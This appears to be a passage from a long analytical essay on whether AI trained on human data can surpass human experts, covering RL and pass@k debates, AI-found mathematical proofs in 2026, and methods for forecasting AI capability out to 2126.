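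The result holds only under certain conditions. Low temperature is necessary in Zhang and colleagues' setting, where every expert is equally likely to label any position. Without it, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best of them. The experts' mistakes must also differ. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model that picks the most common move falls into it every time. This probably explains the third model's failure, because the stronger players' moves varied less. Zhang and colleagues say that a 1,000-rated player is like a noisy 1,500-rated one, but a 1,500-rated player isn't like a noisy 2,000-rated one. The proof also assumes that the positions are of the kinds the model saw in training. Zhang and colleagues say that none of this is evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

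In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call removing errors "denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outdo its sources. In their experiment with fictional facts, a hundred simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts, but denoising let the model answer over 80% of questions correctly because the experts' wrong answers were scattered. In "selection", a model learns law from lawyers and medicine from doctors, which works if experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. In "generalization", it combines facts that no single expert has. For example, if one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, only someone who has learned from both can say where the company's founder was born.

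These routes could take a model well past any one person, since nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of the scientific literature. But they lead at most to what Boden calls combinational creativity.

### Does RL add abilities or make old ones reliable?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results instead of for imitating people, so in principle it removes the limit set by human examples. Programs trained this way on Go and Atari games discovered strategies that nobody had shown them. Researchers disagree about whether language models do the same.

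Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. For a problem that it solves with probability *p* on each try,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Pass@256 therefore measures roughly what a model can do at all, while pass@1 measures what it does reliably.

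Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's pass@1, the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, while lowering its pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL raises A to 90% but cuts B to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

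Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. They also read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions already within the base model's reach. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model improved results at every value of *k*.

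If this were true of all RL, the data argument would still hold, because pretraining data would limit what a model could do and RL would only help it reach that limit.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with eight tries per problem. Once a model solves a problem in one try out of eight, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it does narrow the model's range of solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model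 had failed 256 times, but pass@256 still fell because it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their refined method solved 19 of 30 problems from a 2025 competition within 256 tries, compared with 16 for the base model. On three other benchmarks, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. These results modestly support the view that RL adds abilities, but it is hard to say what counts as new. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each try will fail all 256 tries 46% of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may only have been unlikely to be solved.

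Other results mostly support Yue and colleagues on short problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model could solve each one within 64 tries. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by half a point on average. They then added three rounds of training in which a teacher model wrote solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of the learner's ability, and pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base model's. A few examples were enough to raise the learner's limit, but they had to come from outside the learner.

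Experiments on combining skills are more encouraging. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made of two linked parts raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 58% to 78%. In Park, Kaur and Arora's *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models playing a game of combining given numbers to reach a target succeeded with solution structures they had not seen in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability to chain steps from two parts to between three and five, but only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL did not help, even though the model had each separate skill. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found that a model needs a little exposure to a rare context in pretraining before it can generalize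 to it.

The distinction between adding abilities and making them reliable also fails on long problems, where gains on each step compound. Suppose a proof has ten difficult steps and a base model gets each one right 5% of the time. The model can already do every step by the pass@256 standard, but it completes the proof about once in ten trillion attempts. If RL raises each step to 80%, the model completes the proof 11% of the time, so for practical purposes it has gained the ability to prove the theorem. Yue and colleagues' finding can therefore be correct for short problems but provide little evidence about how far a reliable model can get by combining short steps.

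### The proofs of 2026

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that this didn't show they could do research, since Olympiad problems have known answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that OpenAI published results on ten long-standing open problems a year after the Olympiad. The tokens used to find the solutions cost about $2,000, and people wrote the solutions up with the model's help.

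It was unclear how many conjectures OpenAI had tried, so Astra's success rate couldn't be calculated. That August, a commenter on Understanding AI guessed that Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of them. The failures included the Millennium problems, famous math questions that carry million-dollar prizes.

One of those was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A version posted five days later has 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too. The shorter version is a reason to doubt that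 the proof depended more on brute labour than on insight, as the original's length might suggest.

The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October, is more informative about originality. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as a class of problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her judgement carries weight because she had worked on the conjecture for years and would be among the first to recognise a familiar method, even in an unfamiliar form.

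A few spectacular cases could still be flukes, or could come from a kind of problem that happens to suit machines. To check this, the LessWrong user djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months of the AI wave, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Ranking by mentions keeps obscure questions that nobody had tried hard to answer from inflating the count, as they can in other tallies. On a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although people had solved some of them years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

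djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a conjecture with a single case, which a fast enough search might find without any new idea. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI relied on them slightly less than people had.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that the value of these results is hard to measure, even though submissions of new papers have doubled within a year in some areas of mathematics. A count of solved problems gives equal weight to a proof that opens up a field and one that settles a question but leads to no further work.

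People contributed to these results. Alpöge guided much of the early work on the Riemann hypothesis, but Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People also helped to prepare the manuscripts for Astra's ten results. And people had posed all of these famous problems long before, stated them exactly and recognised that they mattered.

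### Where nobody can check the answer

There is no proof checker for fiction, humour or the choice of research questions. The lesson of the chess experiment also reverses in these areas. Lowering the temperature helps in chess because the most common move in a position is often a good one, but the most common next sentence in a story is often a cliché, so a lower temperature removes surprises as well as mistakes.

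In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to compare short passages by humans and AI in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, without telling them which were which. Readers with professional training in writing strongly preferred the human passages when the AI worked only from instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, such readers preferred the AI's passages for both style and quality. This is impressive imitation over a few hundred words, but it doesn't show that AI can develop a style that others would want to imitate.

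Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured something closer to originality in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, and the less creative writers gained most. But their stories were also more similar to one another, so the AI may be giving different writers much the same ideas.

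Verdicts on AI's humour depend on who is judging. In *How funny is ChatGPT?* (Gorenz and Schwarz, 2024), ordinary people rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human-written ones. The professional comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024) mostly found AI's material bland. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to agree on a test than of what AI can do in December 2026.

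Research ideas can be tested by carrying them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had more than 100 language-technology researchers write or review proposals, and the reviewers rated AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. A year later the same team published *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, in which 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Ratings of the AI ideas fell much further than ratings of the human ones, which eliminated the AI ideas' earlier advantage. A proposal can be original because experienced researchers know the idea won't work.

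The best model has reached the borderline of METR's standard for designing evaluations, which is a sign of improvement, but nothing in these areas resembles what happened in mathematics.

### Which claims are left

A system trained on human writing can discover things people didn't know. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so copying could not have supplied the proof. Ord's observation that general-purpose models had produced no new mathematics was true in 2024 but is now badly out of date.

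The claim that AI only recombines existing ideas is harder to refute because "recombines" can mean almost anything. If it covers completely new constructions, then it also covers nearly everything mathematicians do, and Turing's remark about seeds applies to them too. If it doesn't, the Unique Games proof is a counterexample.

Imitation alone may still be unable to take AI far beyond the people it learns from. None of the leading results came from a model that only predicts human text. The systems behind them also used RL, long reasoning and exact checking. The chess experiment is still the best evidence of what pure imitation can do, and its gains came from removing errors. But developers stopped relying on imitation alone some time ago, so a forecaster can accept that it is limited without expecting AI to stop at the human level.

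Byrnes's claim about concepts is still open. In March 2026, Byrnes understood mathematicians to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. One new construction weakens that claim, but a construction can settle a conjecture without becoming a way of thinking that others take up. A fair test would be whether mathematicians build on the construction, and whether definitions first introduced by a model start to appear in papers on other subjects. That test will take years, and the linear algebra experiment would be quicker.

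Success in mathematics also does not show that AI has the taste to choose important problems for itself. Mathematics is about as favourable a field as AI could have, with exact questions, answers that are easy to check, and a long list of problems that people had already judged important.

Even if AI never acquires transformational creativity, it could still do most economically useful cognitive work better than human experts. Most accountants, programmers and radiologists do expert work without ever changing the rules of their field. Doubt that AI will ever found a new science is therefore a reason to doubt the most ambitious predictions for 2126, but only a weak reason to doubt that AI will surpass people at most paid cognitive work.

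## Stretching a forecast from years to a century

Most of what will shape AI over the next five years already exists in some form, including the companies, chip factories and research ideas. A forecaster can therefore extend current trends, adjust for known plans and expect to be wrong by a moderate factor. By 2126, each of those trends will have had time to stop more than once. But a century is also long enough for slow processes to finish, so someone with no idea what AI will be like in 2040 may still have good reasons for a view on whether it will surpass people before 2126.

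### The record of long-range forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took thirty-nine. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Turing was more cautious, predicting in his 1950 paper that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes. He expected such a computer to store about 10<sup>9</sup> bits, close to the memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000. Computers reached this level of imitation about a quarter of a century late. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that questioners took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

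For the predicted events that have happened, these pioneers misjudged the wait by a factor of 1.5 to 4, an error that would be tolerable in a hundred-year forecast. But famous predictions about AI are a small and unrepresentative sample. A fairer test needs a long list of forecasts that one person wrote down in advance and someone else scored.

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. By their ratings, about 45 of the 100 were accurate. They gave high marks to satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, and their lowest marks to human hibernation and mining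 with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener did much better on computers and communication, where about 80% of their forecasts came true. That should encourage AI forecasters only a little, because chips improved at a steady exponential rate throughout those thirty-three years, and most of the successful forecasts described what people would do with cheaper computing and communication. Simon, who forecast what the same machines would be able to think, was badly wrong.

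Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Muehlhauser doubts that they meant something weaker, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations that they put at between 17% and 83%, which implies more than 83% for each item on the main list. Their overconfidence shows in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Giving 90% to 100 forecasts of which 45 come true scores 0.45, while giving 50% to every one scores 0.25. Giving 90% to only the forecasts about computers and communication would have scored 0.17.

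Forecasters who extend the present can also be too pessimistic. Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every contingency. As Erdil recounts, deep learning proved them wrong within a decade, because programmers don't write the rules that a language model follows.

Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. In his 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he found that he could learn little from the historical record. Most old forecasts came without probabilities, many were too vague to score, and there was rarely a simple baseline to compare them with. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Muehlhauser commissioned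 a study of at least 400 old forecasts, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), and found its results hard to learn from too. Fye and colleagues had concluded in 2013 that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, but he was unconvinced by how both studies defined a random guess.

Some of the precise forecasts look impressive because they concern quantities that change slowly. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the *rise* by about a quarter. AI capability does not change slowly, so forecasts of it lack this advantage.

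The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the most careful studies of expert forecasts, using questions with clear-cut answers. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years, and by less than Muehlhauser had assumed, although people often cite the work as showing that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders, and accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise gave no advantage from the start. So some knowledge is possible 25 years ahead in favourable cases, but no comparable study covers a hundred years.

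### How errors grow with the range

For technologies with a measured trend, a formula describes how quickly forecasts go wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data on 53 technologies. Most of the costs fell exponentially, but at very different rates. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The errors from all 53 technologies fitted a single distribution once they had adjusted for how erratic each technology was and how far ahead the forecast went.

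Their model is a random walk with drift: each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random surprise. Leaving out a correction for surprises that carry over into the next year, the typical error in the logarithm is:

typical error = *σ* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *σ* is the size of a typical yearly surprise, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root comes from future surprises, which partly cancel out. The second comes from error in the estimated slope of the trend, which doesn't cancel out because it pushes the forecast in the same direction every year.

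Suppose a typical surprise multiplies or divides a quantity by 1.5. The table gives the factor by which a forecast would typically miss.

| Years ahead | With 7 years of data | With 70 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 7.7 million | 550 |

With seven years of data, error in the slope accounts for over 90% of the variance in a forecast a hundred years ahead. Measuring today's AI more accurately would barely help. Forecasters need a longer record, which doesn't exist for language models.

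Extrapolating a trend over cumulative effort instead of time doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

Yet the same formula makes it almost certain that the time horizon will pass a threshold such as the length of a working career. On the slowest of METR's trends, the logarithm of the time horizon would grow by 129 in a century, with a typical error of 16. Reaching that threshold takes growth of only 7.6, so missing it would require an error nearly eight times the typical size. The result is this certain only because the formula treats the growth rate as uncertain but assumes that the trend never ends. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of an ending separately.

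### How trends end

The airspeed record rose for decades as jets replaced propellers and better engines replaced the first jets, each taking over when the previous type reached its limit. The record stopped rising in 1976, at about 3,500 km/h. Alexander thinks this was because nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation of engines.

Processor clock speeds rose 760-fold, from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and have less than doubled since. Faster chips had become too hot, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which kept computation per dollar growing. Extrapolating from the years before 2004 would have given a badly wrong forecast of clock speed but a roughly correct forecast of computation per dollar. Growth in pretraining on human text could likewise end while AI progress continues.

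Alexander collects examples of official forecasters making the opposite mistake. The International Energy Agency's outlook showed new solar installations levelling off year after year, while they actually kept growing. The agency describes these as scenarios based on existing policies, not predictions, though many readers used them as predictions. The United Nations also repeatedly projected that the decline in birth rates was about to slow. South Korea's birth rate may at last have flattened, but Colombia's and Chile's were still falling when Alexander wrote.

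We can't judge how likely the AI trend is to end from examples like these, because optimists can cite solar power and pessimists aircraft. Muehlhauser makes the same complaint about most arguments over long-range forecasting.

### Lindy's law

Alexander's default for a trend nobody understands is Lindy's law, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a process lasts for a total time *T*, and an observer comes across it at a random moment, when it is *a* years old. The fraction already over, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least *t* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *t*, which means that the fraction is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*). So:

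probability of lasting *t* more years = *a*/(*a* + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *a* gives one half, so the median remaining life equals the age so far. The average is infinite because a few processes last extremely long, so Lindy's law holds only for medians.

Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. That gives it a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting two more years, and so his 22% chance of ending sooner. Its chance of lasting another hundred years is 7/107, about 6.5%. But someone could equally date the trend from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, which would make the hundred-year chance 70/170, about 41%.

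| Start of the trend | Age in years | 2 more years | 10 more years | 100 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: faster growth in METR's time horizon | 3 | 60% | 23% | 3% |
| 2019: scaling of language models | 7 | 78% | 41% | 6.5% |
| 2012: deep learning | 14 | 88% | 58% | 12% |
| 1956: AI as a field | 70 | 97% | 88% | 41% |
| 1890: punched-card machines in the US census | 136 | 99% | 93% | 58% |

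The choice of starting date largely determines a century-long forecast but affects a two-year forecast much less. Each date is correct for a different trend. The trend from 2019 is very fast growth from scaling up one kind of model, while the trend from 1956 is the progress that a research field kept making on average, through two collapses in funding. The 1956 trend is much more likely to continue until 2126, but much less would follow if it did.

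A threshold forecast only needs the trend to last until AI crosses the threshold. METR's slowest trend would take 5.9 years to reach tasks as long as a working career, and a seven-year-old trend has a 54% chance of lasting that long. The fastest would take 2.7 years but is only three years old, so its chance is 53%. Both are about eight times the 6.5% chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts another century. But they cover only tasks that a program can grade, so they are very different from the probability that AI surpasses people at most work.

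Lindy's law has other weaknesses. It assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but people started asking how long AI progress would last because it had become spectacular. If interest peaks when growth is fastest, they are probably asking near the middle of a sigmoid. Many other trends ended early without anyone asking how long they would last. The rule also ignores anything else the forecaster knows, so it would give a 100-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 200. And a trend can "end" by speeding up, as METR's seems to have done around 2024.

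Alexander recommends the rule only in "conditions of true ignorance", and forecasters know a good deal about some of the inputs to AI.

### Computing power, energy and money

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year for a century, the computing power sold each quarter would increase by a factor of about 10<sup>40</sup>.

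The energy required rules that out. *But won't we run out of data*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that leading AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, electricity use grows about 1.8-fold. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 has nearly a gigawatt of computing equipment. If that one site's demand grew at this rate, it would exceed the world's present electricity supply in 14 years, all the sunlight reaching the Earth in 33, and the Sun's total output in 70.

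Efficiency can't improve at that rate for a century either. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, which is known as Landauer's limit. Today's AI chips do very roughly 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule. Even if each operation erased only one bit, efficiency could improve only 350-million-fold, which would take less than sixty years at 40% a year. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in theory do better, but nobody has built a useful one.

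Money will probably run short first. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year to $115.8 billion, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If its revenue kept doubling every year and the world economy grew by 3% a year, Nvidia's sales would exceed world output in a little over eight years. Growth in AI spending must slow towards the growth rate of the whole economy long before then.

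The supplement argues that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding, is unlikely. Earlier winters came when governments lost patience with AI that didn't work, whereas private investors now fund AI that has paying customers. This is a fair point about the earlier winters, but private investors can withdraw their money faster than governments, and the AI100 panel doubts that AI earns back what is spent on it.

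In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), the time horizon depends on computing power and algorithms. Spending on computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms, so when that spending slows, both inputs slow. The model assumes that better software alone could not keep progress accelerating.

The growth of the last few years almost certainly can't continue for even twenty more. Although this strongly suggests that the trend will slow, it is very weak evidence that AI will remain less capable than people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which surveys possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, notes that the fundamental limits may be well above what practical systems can use. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the world's present electricity supply could power about 35 billion of them.

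### Algorithms, and AI that does AI research

Better algorithms can advance AI without more power stations or chips. The supplement cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold drop each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the recent rate at about sixfold a year.

This can't continue for a century either. At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take a single operation 33 years from now. Some past gains were also one-off corrections. The large gains listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* include the switch in 2017–2018 from an older design to the transformer, which underlies modern language models, and the discovery in 2022 that developers had been balancing model size and data badly, a mistake that can't be corrected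 a second time.

Some algorithms also help only with a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer improved efficiency 10 to 50 times at large scale, while several such innovations did little or even hurt in small experiments. If the best ideas are like this, researchers with few chips would struggle even to recognise them.

The number of good researchers is another bottleneck, which AI could remove by doing the research itself. Three leading companies published evidence on this in 2026, and their reports differ.

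Anthropic reported the fastest change. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Based on eleven weeks of work inside the company, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

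OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of activity, such as the number of experiments. OpenAI's follow-up that November showed that agents help more with some research tasks than with others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They monitored training runs well but failed 75% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users.

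In *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind found that its capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But a month later, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

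The reports conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure how much work AI does, while Google's index measures how fast the results improve. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At a 90% share, it would go ten times as fast. The work that AI can't yet do limits the overall speed, so AI's share can rise a long way before progress speeds up much, and then progress can speed up suddenly.

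Whether that would continue depends on how hard the next improvements are to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits within five years, so progress becomes explosive until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. If each takes 20% more time, fewer than 17 doublings fit into a century. One year of noisy data from one company, with most of the best evidence redacted, isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The difference is enormous for a ten-year forecast but matters less for a hundred-year threshold forecast, since even the slow case multiplies research ability about 100,000-fold.

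### What people learn from

People need very little text to learn, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a shortage of text will keep AI below human ability for a century. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on as much language as a child gets, assumes that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. An adult who heard and read 50,000 words a day for fifty years would still take in less than a billion. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 12 trillion words, at least 12,000 times as many. The supplement concludes that a developer who runs out of data will be delayed only until someone invents more efficient methods.

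Sceptics rightly answer that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years preparing the brain. But evolution had to pass on its results through the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. Llama 3's training text comes to about 60 terabytes, 80,000 times as much. Erdil estimates that the part of the genome that could specify a learning algorithm is much less than 100 megabytes. Algebra and contract law are also too recent for evolution to have stored any knowledge of them. People mainly inherit a good way of learning, and developers could in principle find one without more text.

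A better objection is that children also learn through their senses. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, has long argued that a young child has seen more data than any language model has been trained on. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, each eye sends 72 terabytes during the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in her first four years, a little more than all the text Llama 3 was trained on.

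People who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent as sighted people. Helen Keller, who lost both sight and hearing before she was two, learned language through touch and graduated from Radcliffe College. Most of what an eye sends is also repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. If sensory data does turn out to be essential, cameras and robots can record as much as anyone wants, so the supply of human writing would still not be the limit. Children also have the advantage of choosing what to look at and trying things out, which recordings don't offer. An AI would have to get that by acting in the world, which is slow but possible.

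We can't tell from any of this how long the search for a better learning method will take. People knew from birds that heavy things could fly, but four centuries passed between Leonardo's designs for flying machines and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. We know from the Sun that fusion works, and physicists have been trying to build a fusion power plant for seventy years.

Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations to find the brain's learning algorithm, and that AI developers had used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> in their own search by early 2025. Since nobody knows how many are needed, he treats every tenfold step up to 10<sup>45</sup> as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the fifteen steps above 10<sup>30</sup>, which gives a 20% chance of success by then, and he halves this to 10% to allow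 for errors in the model. He thinks the true chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

Energy limits how far the same calculation goes in a century. If chips became a million times more efficient and the search used all the world's present electricity for fifty years, it would reach about 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> operations, or nearly ten of the fifteen steps, which gives 65% before any discount. With 1% of the electricity, the figure would be about 50%, because a hundredfold cut removes only two steps. These percentages depend heavily on the even spread over the steps, which is a guess, but not on how much text people have written.

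## Combining the arguments into a probability

Arguments about AI's future can't simply be added up, because they bear on different things. A shortage of text is a problem for one way of building AI, a shortage of money is a problem for any way that needs expensive chips, and a doubt that machines can be creative applies to every way there is. A forecaster can still get a probability out of them:

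1. Fix the threshold and the dates. The examples below use AI that performs most or all economically useful cognitive tasks better than human experts do, by the end of 2036 and by the end of 2126.
2. Choose a prior, meaning an estimate made before looking at what current AI can do.
3. Split the future into cases that don't overlap and that cover everything.
4. Give each case a weight, and estimate the chance of crossing the threshold in each.
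5. Change the inputs one at a time to see which of them the answer depends on.

### A prior from decades of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956. This person knows only how much effort the field has made and that it has not yet succeeded. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

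The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, then after *n* failures the chance of success next year is 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 64 failures by 2020, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

Davidson rejects the rule because it gives a chance of one half in the very first year, and nobody in 1956 should have thought AGI that likely by 1957. (He distrusts Lindy's law for the same reason.) He starts instead from a first-year chance of 1/*X*. In his preferred version, the chance of success within the next *t* years is then:

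*t*/(*X* + *n* + *t* − 1)

To choose *X*, he considered how often people succeed at comparable things, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He settled on a range from 100 to 1,000, with 300 in the middle. The right-hand column of the table shows the results of his formula for the hundred years from the end of 2026.

| First-year chance | AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | AGI by 2126, as seen from 2026 |
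|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 58% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 21% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 9% |

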